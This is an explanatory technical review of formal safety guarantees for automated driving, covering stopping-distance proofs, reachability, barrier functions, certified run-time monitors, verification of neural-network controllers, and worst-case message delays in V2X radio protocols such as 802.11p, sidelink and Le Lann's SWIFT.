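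The theorem assumes that every car receives accurate information within time ε and can identify the car directly ahead. It also assumes that lanes are straight and that a new acceleration takes effect instantly. Loos and colleagues left inaccurate sensors and curved lanes to future work.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) pointed out that the RSS rules had been stated with equations but not in a formal logic. In *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), researchers formalised RSS in KeYmaera X, KeYmaera's successor, and proved that cars obeying it do not collide lengthwise. They also compiled the model into Python in a way that preserves the proof, to run the same rules in a simulator.

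### Computing where every car could be

Loos and colleagues needed a person to find the invariant. Reachability analysis requires less work from the engineer because a computer calculates everywhere that other road users could reach in the next few seconds, and the car chooses a path that avoids those places.

For example, a car at 30 m/s that can brake at 9 m/s² and accelerate at 2 m/s² will travel between 25.5 and 31 m in the next second, a range of 5.5 m. After two seconds the range is 22 m, and after three it is almost 50 m. Steering also widens the region the car could occupy. If the computer predicts far enough ahead, the regions of nearby cars fill the road and leave no path.

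Researchers therefore look only a short way ahead and leave some behaviour out of the analysis. According to *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018), reachability work by Althoff and colleagues excludes actions that would make the other driver solely responsible for an accident. This method or RSS can guarantee that a car will not cause a collision in the next one or two seconds. But a car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² takes 7.5 seconds to stop, so the planner also has to show that the car will still be able to stop when that time is up, which again requires something like an invariant.

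The amount of computation depends on the method. A simple method divides each variable into 100 ranges and checks every combination. Two cars in a lane have three variables (the gap and two speeds), which gives a million combinations. Five cars have nine variables and 10¹⁸ combinations. Faster methods enclose the reachable region in simple shapes, but these shapes include places that no car could reach, so the car brakes more often than it needs to.

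### Barrier functions

A control barrier function gives each situation a score, h, that is positive when the car is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The controller may let the score fall, but it must slow the fall as the score approaches zero. If the controller can always do this, the score never becomes negative.

Suppose that the rear car has to stay at least two seconds behind the front car, so h is the gap minus twice the rear car's speed. One version of the rule limits the rear car's acceleration to:

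(v₂ − v₁ + 0.5h) / 2

With the rear car at 30 m/s, the front car at 25 m/s and a gap of 70 m, h is 10 and the acceleration limit is zero. The rear car may hold its speed but not accelerate, even if its cruise controller is set to a higher speed. At a gap of 64 m, h is 4 and the car has to brake at 1.5 m/s². A computer can calculate the limit at every step in a tiny fraction of a second. *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control* (2016) cites early uses of barrier functions in cruise control and a 2015 test of advanced cruise controllers on scale-model cars.

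It is difficult to find a score that the car's brakes can always keep within its safe range. The rule requires braking at 7.5 m/s² if h is zero while the rear car is travelling at 30 m/s and the front car has slowed to 15 m/s. A car that can brake at only 4 m/s² cannot do this, so this score gives it no guarantee. A better score would use the two cars' stopping distances, as the invariant does.

Checking a candidate score also takes much more computation as the number of variables grows. A standard algebraic check on a polynomial of degree six uses a matrix with 20 rows for three variables and 220 rows for nine. Engineers run the check before the car is sold, so it can take days, but it can still be impractical for large problems.

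### A small monitor for a large controller

A real driving program is far more complicated than any of these rules, and proving all of it correct would take an enormous amount of work. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 10,000 lines of code. Proving it correct took about 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years.

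It takes less work to leave the main controller unproved and add a run-time monitor, a small program that checks each action and overrides unsafe ones. Similarly, the Boeing 777 pairs a complex flight controller with a simpler one, derived from the 747's, that keeps the aircraft within known limits.

On a car, the monitor must also detect what is on the road. Jackson and colleagues want it to be simple enough to verify, to prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions, and not to intervene when nothing is wrong. Snow makes this hard for a monitor that uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, because some pulses bounce off snowflakes. The monitor will keep stopping the car if it treats these reflections as obstacles, but it may miss a motorcycle if it ignores a fixed share of nearby reflections. A program that could distinguish snow from real obstacles might be too complicated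 to verify.

In Certified Control, the main controller does the difficult work and gives the monitor a certificate, which is a selection of lidar points meant to show that the road ahead is clear. The sensor signs the points, so the controller cannot invent them. The monitor checks that every point is at least a stopping distance away, that the points reach the edges of the lane, and that there are no large holes between them. If all three hold, no obstacle wider and taller than the permitted holes can be within the stopping distance. If the controller mistakes an obstacle for snow and discards its points, this leaves a hole, and the monitor rejects the certificate.

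The researchers tried this on a car one tenth of full size, using falling confetti to represent snow. The monitor let the car continue when the way was clear. They then altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered out plastic cables, which represented fallen branches, and the monitor blocked the car. The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its libraries. They proved the monitor's code correct by hand and used a computer to check the geometric argument for up to 100 points.

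However, this small proof supports only a limited claim. The monitor can miss a tall but very thin obstacle, and it cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. It checks only where objects are now, so it would not react to a child about to run into the lane. The model car could not measure its speed accurately enough, so the experiment used the stopping distance for its top speed.

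### Neural networks at the wheel

Researchers have also applied monitors to neural networks, which learn to drive from examples and contain no readable rules. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) first proved a following rule much like the one from 2011, but allowed the car's reaction time and braking strength to vary within limits during the trip. They then trained a network in a public highway simulator to choose between braking, holding its speed and accelerating.

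In 1,000 runs in which the car in front made an emergency stop, the car controlled by the network crashed 996 times, although every run started from a position where braking in time would have prevented a crash. There were no crashes with a monitor based on the proof, or with a "shield", which picks the action the network ranks highest among those that the proof allows.

The network had learned badly because cars in the simulator rarely brake hard. It had also been trained with full-strength brakes, although the specification allowed weaker ones. The researchers also manually analysed existing networks for the same simulator and found that the simulator's default "brake" command could make a car speed up. The command lowered the car's target speed, and a car already travelling below the new target accelerated to reach it.

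They also tried to verify the network itself, using a program that searches all the inputs allowed by the proof for any that make the network choose an unsafe action. If it finds none, the network needs no monitor. For the first network, the program found 14,917 unsafe regions in 3.6 hours.

Prebet and colleagues made the second network smaller, with two layers of 16 neurons, and trained it with frequent emergency stops. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, which puts the crash rate below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, for starting positions like those in the test. Yet the verifier found 11,059 unsafe regions, and when the researchers simulated one case from each with the front car braking hard, 8,713 ended in a crash. So 1,000 successful runs can miss thousands of crash cases, although these counts do not measure how often such cases would occur on a road.

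In 40 of those cases the car would have crashed even if it had braked, which the proof had ruled out. The simulator's coarse time step caused these false crashes, and they disappeared with a finer step. Almost all the crashes caused by the network remained.

The computation needed for this kind of verification grows exponentially with the size of the network. Prebet and colleagues' second network had 32 neurons in its two layers, and it received the positions and speeds of the cars as numbers. A network that has to find those cars in a camera image is much larger. The experiments were also run entirely in simulation, so they do not show how well the monitor would work with real sensors and brakes.

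### Does robotics have the proofs?

According to Le Lann, robotics has proofs but V2X has none. Robotics does have good proofs about motion. A computer has checked the theorem for any number of cars, and Symbolaris' *Case Study*, a web page about that work, also lists a 2017 proof of obstacle avoidance for ground robots.

These theorems assume that the car's measurements of position and speed are correct. A small, known error is easy to allow for. If the radar may overstate the gap by 2 m, the car adds 2 m to its following distance. If the radar may overstate the front car's speed by 1 m/s, the car at 30 m/s adds about 3.3 m. But no margin helps if the perception software fails to detect a stationary lorry. Jackson and colleagues observe that research on reachability and on deductive proof assumes that someone else has made perception reliable.

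Nobody has a comparable theorem for the learned perception in deployed cars, partly because computing power is limited. Engineers also lack an exact definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, which they would need to prove that a program recognises pedestrians. Developers use machine learning because they cannot write that definition. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, suggest that some vision systems may be impossible to verify for the properties that matter to safety. Researchers can sometimes prove that small changes to a particular image leave a network's output unchanged, but Bloomfield and colleagues argue that this provides no evidence that the whole system is robust.

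Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose a statistical solution. They require that at least two independent sensing subsystems can detect each object, and calculate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving are then enough to support a rate of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. Roughly, two subsystems that each fail once in 32,000 hours would fail together at about that rate, and confirming either one's failure rate at 95% confidence takes about 95,000 hours without a failure. The calculation assumes that the two fail independently, which Butler and Finelli showed testing cannot confirm at such low rates. Heavy snow, for instance, can blind a camera and a lidar at the same time.

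Le Lann also doubts machine learning. The 2019 report accepts it for recognising objects but denies it a central role in safety, because the data go out of date and nobody can say how many crashes it would take before the learning is "good enough". Accepting learned recognition is hard to reconcile with insisting on worst-case proof, since a car that does not recognise an obstacle will not brake for it. Le Lann (2011) was less generous to the field, calling most safety proofs for platoons "intricate and incomplete" in *Cohorts and Groups for Safe and Efficient Autonomous Driving on Highways*.

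The contrast with V2X is also weaker than Le Lann suggests because Loos and colleagues' theorem applies whether a car learns about its neighbours from radar or by radio, as long as the information is accurate and arrives within ε. *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers* (Loos, Witmer and colleagues, 2013) combined a verified cruise controller with a model of wireless communication, and found that waiting longer for an update makes it more likely to arrive but lowers the acceleration that is safe in the meantime. Robotics lacks a proof that the information is correct, while V2X has to show that the sender's information is correct and also lacks a proof that it arrives in time.

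### Blame and guesswork

Le Lann objects that RSS settles blame instead of proving safety, and that cars which do not communicate have to guess what the others will do. Le Lann imagines a child running into the street, causing a car to swerve into the one beside it. The second car could not have predicted the swerve, the child disappears, and the driver who swerved gets the blame. To prove safety without communication, designers would have to analyse every chain of events that could force a car off its expected path, including several cars swerving at once.

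Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had addressed much of this criticism two years earlier. They argue that no one can guarantee that a car will never be in an accident. A car in the middle lane with others on all sides cannot stop one of them from hitting it, and it could avoid such situations only by staying in the car park. They therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. They derive this aim from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others.

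The objection about blame is fair for RSS as a whole but not for its rule for following distance, which is a theorem about collisions. If the front car stays within its braking limit and the rear car responds as required, they do not collide, regardless of who would have been at fault. RSS guarantees that there will be no accidents if every road user follows all the rules. *Vision Zero* (2019) extends the same guarantee to driver assistance, also on the condition that everyone complies.

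The objection about guessing is stronger. The rear car has to guess B, the limit on the front car's braking, although it does not have to predict when or how hard the front car will brake within that limit. The front car is more likely to exceed a lower B, which would invalidate the proof, but a higher B requires longer gaps. With no limit on B, the rear car must assume that the front car can stop instantly, and it needs a gap of 135 m at 30 m/s. Le Lann uses this "brick wall" rule between cohorts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values so that every car makes the same assumptions, though a regulated value can still be wrong for a particular car.

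Even if cars announced their lane changes to each other, they would still have to guess whether a child is about to run into the road. For Le Lann's example, RSS has the rule that a car must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. The car should therefore brake, and swerve only if the space beside it is clear. This protects the neighbouring vehicle, but the car may still hit the child.

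### What the car cannot see

Even perfect sensors cannot detect a hazard hidden behind a truck. In *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity*, Shetty, Yu and colleagues (2020) argue that, because of hidden hazards, no unconnected car can guarantee safety without holding up traffic.

In their main example, a car waits to turn left across oncoming traffic at an American junction. A queue of vehicles waiting to turn the other way blocks its view. An oncoming driver in the next lane first sees the turning car from 12 m away. That driver reacts in 0.7 seconds, which is quick, and brakes at 4 m/s². The driver can stop in time only if:

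v² ≤ 2 × 4 × (12 − 0.7v)

The highest speed that satisfies this is about 7.4 m/s, or 17 mph. At 25 mph the driver would need 23 m to stop. Turning therefore cannot be proved safe at normal speeds, however good the turning car's software is.

Shetty and colleagues then relax the requirement to allow a risk of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per turn, their estimate for the San Francisco junction with the most crashes of this kind. The car has no information on how busy the hidden lane is, so it watches for gaps in the traffic. By their calculation, it would have to detect no oncoming car for 443 seconds before it could turn.

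That number is less certain than the speed limit. It is the wait needed for 99.99% confidence that the lane is quiet enough. At the usual 95%, the wait falls to about 144 seconds, which is still far too long for a busy junction. The car might also know from earlier trips how much traffic to expect, or creep forward to see more than 12 m. Human drivers face the same blocked view. Waymo's cars rely on their own sensors and still crash much less often than human drivers, which suggests that hidden hazards do not stop an unconnected car from being safer than average. But the overall crash rate does not show how well the cars handle this particular turn.

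Hidden pedestrians are a similar problem. Shetty and colleagues estimate that when a car sees a pedestrian too late to stop before the crossing, there is a 1.3% to 1.6% chance that the pedestrian is where the car can't avoid them by braking or accelerating. Drivers who break the rules also create hazards. On one approach to a junction in Maryland, detectors recorded about one red-light violation for every three signal changes around midday, so a proof that assumes everyone complies would often not apply there.

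An unconnected car can still be safe if it avoids left turns, and the delivery company UPS plans its routes to avoid them. The result is best read as a limit on combining safety with efficiency, and Le Lann demands both. It supports Le Lann's view that on-board sensors are not enough, but the proposed remedy is a roadside sensor, and Le Lann's principles forbid relying on roadside equipment. A direct message from the oncoming car would comply with those principles, but that car would need a radio, and a pedestrian may not have one.

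The roadside sensor's warning must also arrive by a deadline. Shetty and colleagues place the sensor 56 m before the point where the paths cross, assuming oncoming traffic at 30 mph and a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react. That distance allows no time for transmitting the warning. Each tenth of a second of radio delay would move the sensor another 1.3 m back, so an engineer can choose a position that always works only if the delay has a worst-case bound.

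## Bounding the delay of vehicle radio messages

A proof about stopping distances can use radio data instead of radar data only if the data arrive within a time that the engineer knows in advance. Loos and colleagues called this time ε and assumed a value for it. To find a real value, the engineer must work out how long a radio may wait for its turn to transmit and how many of its messages may get lost. The time until a message gets through has no fixed upper limit for the two main families of V2X radio.

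### Distance instead of time

Le Lann objected that the usual 100 ms target leaves out speed and message loss. In 100 ms, a car covers 1.4 m at 50 km/h but 6.9 m at 250 km/h. Le Lann instead proposed the Bounded Move requirements, which limit how far a vehicle may travel while messages go back and forth. The unit is the "car slot", the shortest stretch of road that one car takes up in dense traffic, which is about 7 m (5 m for the car and 2 m for the gap). The limits apply to the worst traffic density, channel load and message loss that the designer assumes.

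| What the vehicles are doing | Distance allowed | Time this gives at 100 km/h | At 250 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for access to the channel | "significantly" less than 7 m | well under 252 ms | well under 101 ms |
| Passing a message along the whole line, with acknowledgements | less than 7 m | 252 ms | 101 ms |
| Reaching an agreement | less than 14 m | 504 ms | 202 ms |

A radio that always delivered and acknowledged messages along the line within 100 ms, even with losses, would meet the second limit at speeds up to 252 km/h. The number in the usual target is therefore reasonable, but nobody has specified when it has to hold.

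Le Lann reasons that if each vehicle has moved by no more than one or two slots, the situation is still close to the one the messages describe. The 7 m limit is a little arbitrary, and Le Lann accepts that other limits would work if they were strict enough. But distance is a sensible measure for braking because an engineer can compare it directly with the gap between vehicles.

That comparison also shows that the requirements don't prevent every collision. If the rear car is 2 m behind and starts braking 7 m late, it hits the front car. The limits make more sense for manoeuvres that vehicles announce in advance, such as lane changes, with on-board sensors monitoring the gap.

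### Waiting for the channel in 802.11p

An 802.11p radio sends an ordinary beacon as follows, without any central controller:

1. It listens. If the channel stays free for about 0.11 ms, it transmits.
2. If the channel is busy, the radio draws a random number from 0 to 15.
3. Once the channel has again been free for 0.11 ms, the radio counts down from that number, one step every 0.013 ms. It pauses whenever another radio transmits, and resumes after the next free 0.11 ms.
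4. It transmits when the count reaches zero.
5. Receivers do not acknowledge a broadcast, so the sender can't tell whether the beacon arrived and doesn't repeat it.

The long delays come from the pauses in step 3. Suppose that each time the channel becomes free, another radio transmits first with probability q, independently of what happened before. The probability of k interruptions in a row is then qᵏ. This shrinks as k grows but never reaches zero, so the delay has no upper bound.

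How fast the probability of a long delay falls depends on the traffic. A 300-byte beacon occupies the channel for about 0.45 ms at the usual data rate, so each interruption adds about 0.56 ms. If q is 0.5, a run of 20 interruptions has a probability of about one in a million and adds 11 ms. If q is 0.95, a run with that probability has 270 interruptions and adds about 150 ms.

The argument depends on some other radio always having a message ready. If an engineer could cap the number of radios in range and each one's transmission rate, each could interrupt only a limited number of times. The wait would then have a maximum, provided that all the messages fit into the available time.

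Even then, the message might not arrive. Two radios that count down to zero at the same moment, or are too far apart to hear each other, can garble each other's transmissions at a receiver between them. The next beacon usually follows a tenth of a second later, but it can be lost the same way. If each beacon is lost independently with probability c, the probability of losing k in a row is cᵏ, which never reaches zero, so delivery has no maximum delay even where channel access is bounded.

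Heavy traffic makes this worse. Le Lann (2017), in *On safety in ad hoc networks of autonomous and communicating vehicles*, considers a motorway with three lanes in each direction and a vehicle every 12.5 m in each lane. If radios interfere up to 400 m away, up to 384 others can interfere with any one vehicle. If each sends ten beacons a second, together they need about 1.7 seconds of channel time every second. At one beacon a second, they use only 17% of the channel, which is why the European rules let vehicles send fewer beacons when the channel is congested. However, the receiver's information may then be a second old.

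Yao and colleagues estimated the delays in 2013, using a mathematical model and simulations of a highway with a vehicle every 12 m. According to Le Lann, they found an average wait for the channel of 75.3 to 211.8 ms, depending on the load. Before the radio has sent anything, a car at 108 km/h travels 2.3 m in the shorter time and 6.35 m in the longer one, and the longer distance is most of a car slot. Le Lann's other 2017 paper calls the same figures the "highest stochastic delays", which would make them less alarming than averages, but they are not a maximum under either description.

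Like Le Lann, *A Token Based MAC Protocol for Achieving High Reliability in VANET* (2016) criticizes random access. It concludes that 802.11p has difficulty delivering safety messages reliably and on time without acknowledgements, and proposes that vehicles pass around a token that allows its holder to transmit. This prevents much of the competition for the channel, but the token protocol still runs on top of random access.

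### Repeated collisions on cellular sidelink

Cellular sidelink divides the channel into a grid of times and frequencies. In the LTE version, a 20 MHz channel has room for about 500 beacons every 100 ms. Where no base station assigns places in the grid, each vehicle picks its own. *Study of BSM Inter-Packet Gap Tails in C-V2X Networks* (Fouda, Berry and Vukovic, 2023) describes the procedure. The radio checks channel activity over the last second, excludes places that other vehicles have reserved, and picks at random from the quietest fifth. It then uses the same place in every period so that nearby vehicles can avoid it.

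The 5G version works in much the same way. Its rules come from 3GPP, the partnership that writes mobile telephony standards. Under ETSI's *TS 138 321* (2025), a radio that sends every 100 ms draws a number from 5 to 15 and keeps its place for that many messages. It then either keeps the same place again, with a fixed probability, or chooses a new one. The permitted probabilities are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, according to iTecSpec's *6.3.5 Sidelink information elements*, a copy of another 3GPP specification.

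Two vehicles that choose at almost the same moment can pick the same place. Neither can receive while it is transmitting, so neither notices, and they keep colliding until one of them moves. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Improving One-Shot Transmission in NR Sidelink Resource Allocation for V2X Communication*, give a formula for the average length of such a collision. If P is the probability of keeping the place and each count lasts about one second, the average is:

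1 / (1 − P²) seconds

Each time the counts run out, both vehicles keep their places with probability P², so the chance that they are still colliding after m counts is P²ᵐ.

| Probability of keeping the place | Average silence | Distance at 100 km/h | Collisions lasting more than about 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 s | 28 m | none |
| 0.4 | 1.2 s | 33 m | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 s | 43 m | 0.6% |
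| 0.8 | 2.8 s | 77 m | 11% |

At a setting of 0.8, about 1% of these collisions last more than ten seconds, during which a car travels 278 m. A single collision has no maximum duration unless the setting is zero, when it can last at most 15 messages, which is 1.5 seconds or 42 m of travel. But at zero, vehicles choose new places more often and so collide more often, and a vehicle that has just escaped one collision may choose a place that causes another. The two cars on the motorway, with a 14 m gap, had 0.3 seconds to get a warning across.

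If the front and rear cars' messages collide, neither car receives the other's. A third car may still receive the message from the nearer of the two if that car's signal is much stronger.

3GPP has reduced the problem in 5G. Just before a radio first announces the place it has chosen, it checks whether another vehicle has since reserved that place, and if so it picks a different one. *Analytical Model of NR-V2X Mode 2 with Re-Evaluation Mechanism* (2025) finds that this lowers the probability of a collision. The check doesn't help when two vehicles first announce the same place at the same instant, because neither can receive the other's announcement. A radio may also choose a place for a single message, so a designer can send an emergency warning separately from the beacons. The warning could still collide with another message, but it would not be part of a collision that was already repeating.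 5G sidelink also allows acknowledgements for messages to particular vehicles or groups, but not for broadcasts.

To limit repeated message collisions, the standards body SAE has each vehicle keep a second counter, drawn from 2 to 6. When the counter runs out, the vehicle sends one message in a different place. At ten messages a second, one of two vehicles whose messages collide should therefore be heard again within about 0.7 seconds.

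Lee and Kim simulated this with 100 vehicles per kilometre and measured the time between two successful receptions from the same vehicle. Without the remedy, gaps of more than 3.5 seconds occurred with a probability of 1 in 10,000. With it, the probability of a gap longer than 2.2 seconds was at most one in a million. Having vehicles leave the shared place for good as soon as they discovered the collision reduced the 2.2 seconds to 1.7. A vehicle at 100 km/h travels 97 m in 3.5 seconds, 61 m in 2.2 seconds and 47 m in 1.7 seconds.

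The improvement is large, but Lee and Kim's statement that the remedy "bounds" the worst gap is too strong. A gap of 2.2 seconds is three times the 0.7 seconds the counter allows, so the longest gaps must have had other causes, for example because the extra message was also lost. The remedy also makes gaps of 200 to 400 ms more common, because it breaks long silences into shorter ones. The counter counts messages rather than seconds, so its limit grows when cars transmit less often. In the densest traffic, SAE's congestion rules stretch the interval between messages to 0.6 seconds, which raises the limit to 4.2 seconds, though the cars are probably moving slowly by then.

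Fouda and colleagues, whose work Ford partly funded, also found much shorter gaps in their simulations, with only a small fall in the share of messages received. The remedy worked best in light traffic and between nearby vehicles. *Interleaved One-shot Semi-Persistent Scheduling for BSM Transmissions in C-V2X Networks* (2021) reports that it improved the tail of rare long gaps by about 99.6% at 200 m.

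### What recent measurements show

Most published delay figures are still averages. *Latency Components in 5G for Edge Application Discovery and Proximity Services* (2026) cites averages of about 25 ms for cellular sidelink and 10 ms for ITS-G5, measured in particular configurations. The target usually quoted for sidelink is 3 to 10 ms. A vehicle at 100 km/h travels 0.7 m in 25 ms. The 10 ms for ITS-G5 is far below the averages Le Lann quotes for the same type of radio on a crowded highway, so an average is of little use to a buyer unless the channel load is reported with it.

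*Experimental Insights into UDP-Based Video and Control Traffic* (2026) describes how the delay of 802.11p messages varied on a test network of small on-board computers and commercial roadside units. On a quiet channel, the modulation (how densely the radio packs bits into its signal) mattered most. Denser modulation made delays shorter and more consistent, probably because each message took less time to send. On a congested channel, whether a message was addressed to one receiver or many mattered more, and delays varied more for messages to many receivers. This is a concern for beacons, which go to everyone in range.

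802.11bd, the newer version of 802.11p, dates from 2022. According to *Communication Technologies for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026), ETSI adopted it for Europe in 2024. It has better error correction and copes better with fast-moving vehicles, so fewer messages should be lost to a poor signal. But it is compatible with the older radios and shares the channel with them using the same method of listening and waiting a random time, so it still doesn't guarantee a maximum delay.

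Measurements of tail delay for 802.11bd and 5G sidelink in real traffic are hard to find. The closest substitutes are measurements of 5G links through a base station. *Measurement-Driven O-RAN Diagnostics with Tail Latency and Scheduler Indicators* (2026) tested such a network with devices only 2 to 11 m away. Even where 95% of the delays were short, the link occasionally stalled for more than a second. A modem had a much longer tail than a smartphone at the same distance, so a tail measured on one device may not apply to another.

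*Direct-V2X Support with 5G Network-based Communications* (2026) gives a far better figure, but it comes from a model. With 4,150 packets a second, the radio part of the delay stays within 3.1 ms for 99.99% of packets when the network forwards each one to a set of vehicles. The core network and the server add to this delay. Even at 99.99%, a vehicle sending ten beacons a second exceeds the 3.1 ms limit about once every 17 minutes.

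The length of the silences would be a more useful measurement for safety. *Exploiting Repetitions and Interference Cancellation for the 6G-V2X Sidelink Autonomous Mode* (2026) uses the "wireless blind spot probability", the probability that two vehicles receive nothing from each other during a chosen period. For the two cars on the motorway, the period would be 0.3 seconds. Unlike an average loss rate, this measure shows whether losses come in bursts.

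### Protocols with a maximum delay

Engineers can limit how long a vehicle waits to transmit by giving each vehicle its own time slot. If 100 vehicles share a repeating frame of 100 slots, and each slot lasts 1 ms, no vehicle waits more than 100 ms. Assigning the slots is difficult without a central controller, because two newcomers may claim the same slot, or two groups of vehicles that use the same slots may drive into range of each other.

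The frame also grows with the number of vehicles. For the 384 vehicles on Le Lann's motorway, it would last 384 ms, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 10.7 m. This delay is bounded but too long for the Bounded Move requirements.

Le Lann's protocol, SWIFT, gets round this by keeping transmissions short-range and narrow. It works within a cohort, Le Lann's term for a platoon of ranked vehicles. Each vehicle has a forward-facing and a backward-facing antenna, and sets its transmission power for the next vehicle, 2 to 15 m away, but some of the signal carries further. h is the largest number of consecutive vehicles that one transmitter can interfere with, and θ is the longest time a message takes to send.

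All the vehicles take their timing from satellite signals, with on-board clocks as a backup. Each frame has h slots for messages travelling towards the back of the cohort, followed by h slots for messages travelling towards the front. If h is 4, vehicles 1, 5 and 9 can transmit at the same time because they are too far apart to interfere. Every vehicle gets one turn in each direction per frame, so the longest wait for a turn is:

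2hθ = 2 × 4 × 1 ms = 8 ms

A car at 250 km/h travels 0.56 m in that time, which easily meets the first Bounded Move requirement. The number of vehicles on the motorway does not appear in the formula.

A message for the whole cohort passes from neighbour to neighbour. With n vehicles and f losses along the way, it takes at most:

2hθ × (1 + f + (n − 1)/h)

The last fraction is rounded up. Le Lann limits the cohort's size so that its speed in km/h times its number of vehicles is at most 1,000, and works out the cases with no loss and with one loss per link. The table adds two harsher cases, calculated with the same formula.

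| Speed | Vehicles | Losses on each link | Longest time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 km/h | 5 | 0 | 16 ms | 0.8 m |
| 180 km/h | 5 | 1 | 48 ms | 2.4 m |
| 180 km/h | 5 | 3 | 112 ms | 5.6 m |
| 180 km/h | 5 | 4 | 144 ms | 7.2 m |
| 10 km/h | 100 | 0 | 208 ms | 0.6 m |
| 10 km/h | 100 | 1 | 1,000 ms | 2.8 m |

The fast cohort stays within the 7 m limit with three losses on every link, but not with four. Four losses on every link is a pessimistic assumption. A single bad link is more likely, and it can be just as damaging. If one link stays garbled for 300 ms, it loses about 37 turns in a row, and the formula gives a delay of 312 ms, or 15.6 m at 180 km/h. To avoid such a delay, Le Lann's cohort splits at any link that has lost more messages in a row than the design allows, and the rear part drops back.

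The evidence for SWIFT is almost entirely mathematical. Le Lann introduced it in *A Collision-Free MAC Protocol for Fast Message Dissemination in Vehicular Strings*, which, according to its abstract, gives formulas illustrated with numerical examples. The two papers from 2017 repeat the results and report no simulation, prototype or road test. Le Lann calls simulations "irrelevant" to establishing delay bounds.

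If h is 4 and θ is 1 ms, the algebra gives a longest wait of 8 ms without any need for simulation. But it does not show that h is 4 on a real road, where signals reflect off lorries and crash barriers and other cohorts fill the neighbouring lanes. Le Lann accounts for adjacent lanes in the design, and uses 4 only where malicious or irrational behaviour is very unlikely. For a version that withstands attacks, h rises to between 5 and 8, and the longest wait to between 10 and 16 ms. A vehicle at 250 km/h travels only 1.1 m in 16 ms, so the design has some margin. A few days of measurements with real antennas would give good evidence of whether that margin is enough.

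SWIFT also covers only messages along one lane. Lane changes are one of Le Lann's main reasons for wanting radio, but they require a vehicle to send messages to vehicles in the next lane. As of 2017, Le Lann had not published a protocol that bounds the delay of those messages and described it as ongoing work.

### Every bound has conditions

No protocol can deliver a message through a jammed channel. If an attacker can jam every transmission for ten seconds, the worst-case delay is at least ten seconds, however carefully the vehicles take turns transmitting. Fading, in which a signal weakens because of obstacles or reflections, can have the same effect for a shorter time. Any bound on delivery time therefore holds only if no more than a stated number of messages are lost.

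Le Lann (2012) makes the same point in *On the Power of Cohorts*, arguing that if messages can be lost in one round of transmission, nothing prevents the same losses in later rounds. Trucks can block signals between cars, and interference can last for hundreds of milliseconds. With no limit on such losses, the usual protocols may never finish, so Le Lann gives their worst-case time as infinite. The argument also applies to SWIFT's allowance of one lost message per link, which corresponds to an interruption of only about 8 ms.

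Lo Cigno and Segata instead judge a network by what the application needs, because the channel is different for each vehicle and changes all the time. In their view, an emergency braking message is still valid after 200 to 400 ms but definitely too late after 2 to 3 seconds. They also say that sidelink's designers have to change how it allocates the channel, because of the silences described above.

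That tolerance applies to ordinary following distances. A vehicle at 100 km/h travels 11 m during a 400 ms delay, more than twice the 5 m gap in one of the simulated platoons.

An alternative to a conditional bound is a probabilistic one, such as "later than 300 ms no more than once in a million emergencies". Engineers can turn a conditional bound into a probabilistic one if they know how often a link loses more messages than the design allows. Without that figure, they can't tell from the conditional bound how often the vehicle will be in danger. A probabilistic bound with a measured tail is probably the more accurate way to describe a radio, since it includes the cases that the conditional bound leaves out.

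Measuring that tail is also far easier than counting crashes. If about 3 million beacons pass without a 300 ms silence, engineers can be 95% confident that such a silence begins at no more than one beacon in a million. At ten beacons a second, a single pair of vehicles would need 83 hours to collect that many. For a bound of one in a billion, 1,000 pairs would need the same time. However, silences cluster in certain places and in heavy traffic, so consecutive beacons are not independent trials, and the real test would have to be longer and include the worst roads.

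Taking turns still helps. With random access, messages can be lost even when every signal is strong, because the radios interfere with each other. This is most likely when many cars brake and transmit at once. In Fouda and colleagues' simulations, interference from other vehicles was the main cause of long gaps, ahead of weak signals and of radios that were transmitting when they should have been receiving. A protocol like SWIFT prevents collisions within the cohort by design, leaving fading, jamming and outside interference. This shortens the tail and makes the remaining causes easier to study one at a time.

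### What has been proved about V2X delays

Le Lann's claim that V2X has no bounded delays is correct for broadcasts over 802.11p and sidelink. The claim that it has no proofs is too broad, because researchers have derived many results about how these radios behave.

Lee and Kim give a formula for the average length of a repeated collision. *A fixed-point model for semi-persistent scheduling of vehicular safety messages* (2018) derives the distribution of the delay that collisions cause when all the vehicles can hear each other. The distribution is geometric, meaning that each further step of delay is less likely than the last by a constant factor, so the delay has no maximum in this model. *Semi-Persistent Scheduling in NR Sidelink Mode 2* (2023) gives a formula for the share of messages that arrive over 5G sidelink, including the effect of repeated collisions, and checks it against a simulator.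 Fouda and colleagues derive how quickly gaps become rarer as they get longer, and their formula matches the slope of the tail in their simulations. Of these results, theirs is the closest to what a safety engineer needs.

Like the stopping-distance proofs, these are deductions within a model, but they give an average or a probability instead of a limit. Some also rest on assumptions that are doubtful on a real road. For example, *Toward Safe and Energy-Efficient 5G NR V2X Communications in Rural Environments* (2025) proves a lemma about how far a car travels on average before a message reaches it. The lemma assumes that losses are independent, which rules out bursts of lost messages.

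The lemma also seems to count losses that occur after the first successful message. For a car at 100 km/h with ten messages a second and 90% reception, it gives a distance of 5.3 m over ten messages, while the usual calculation for independent losses gives 3.1 m. Overestimating the distance is a safe error, but it shows that published proofs also need checking.

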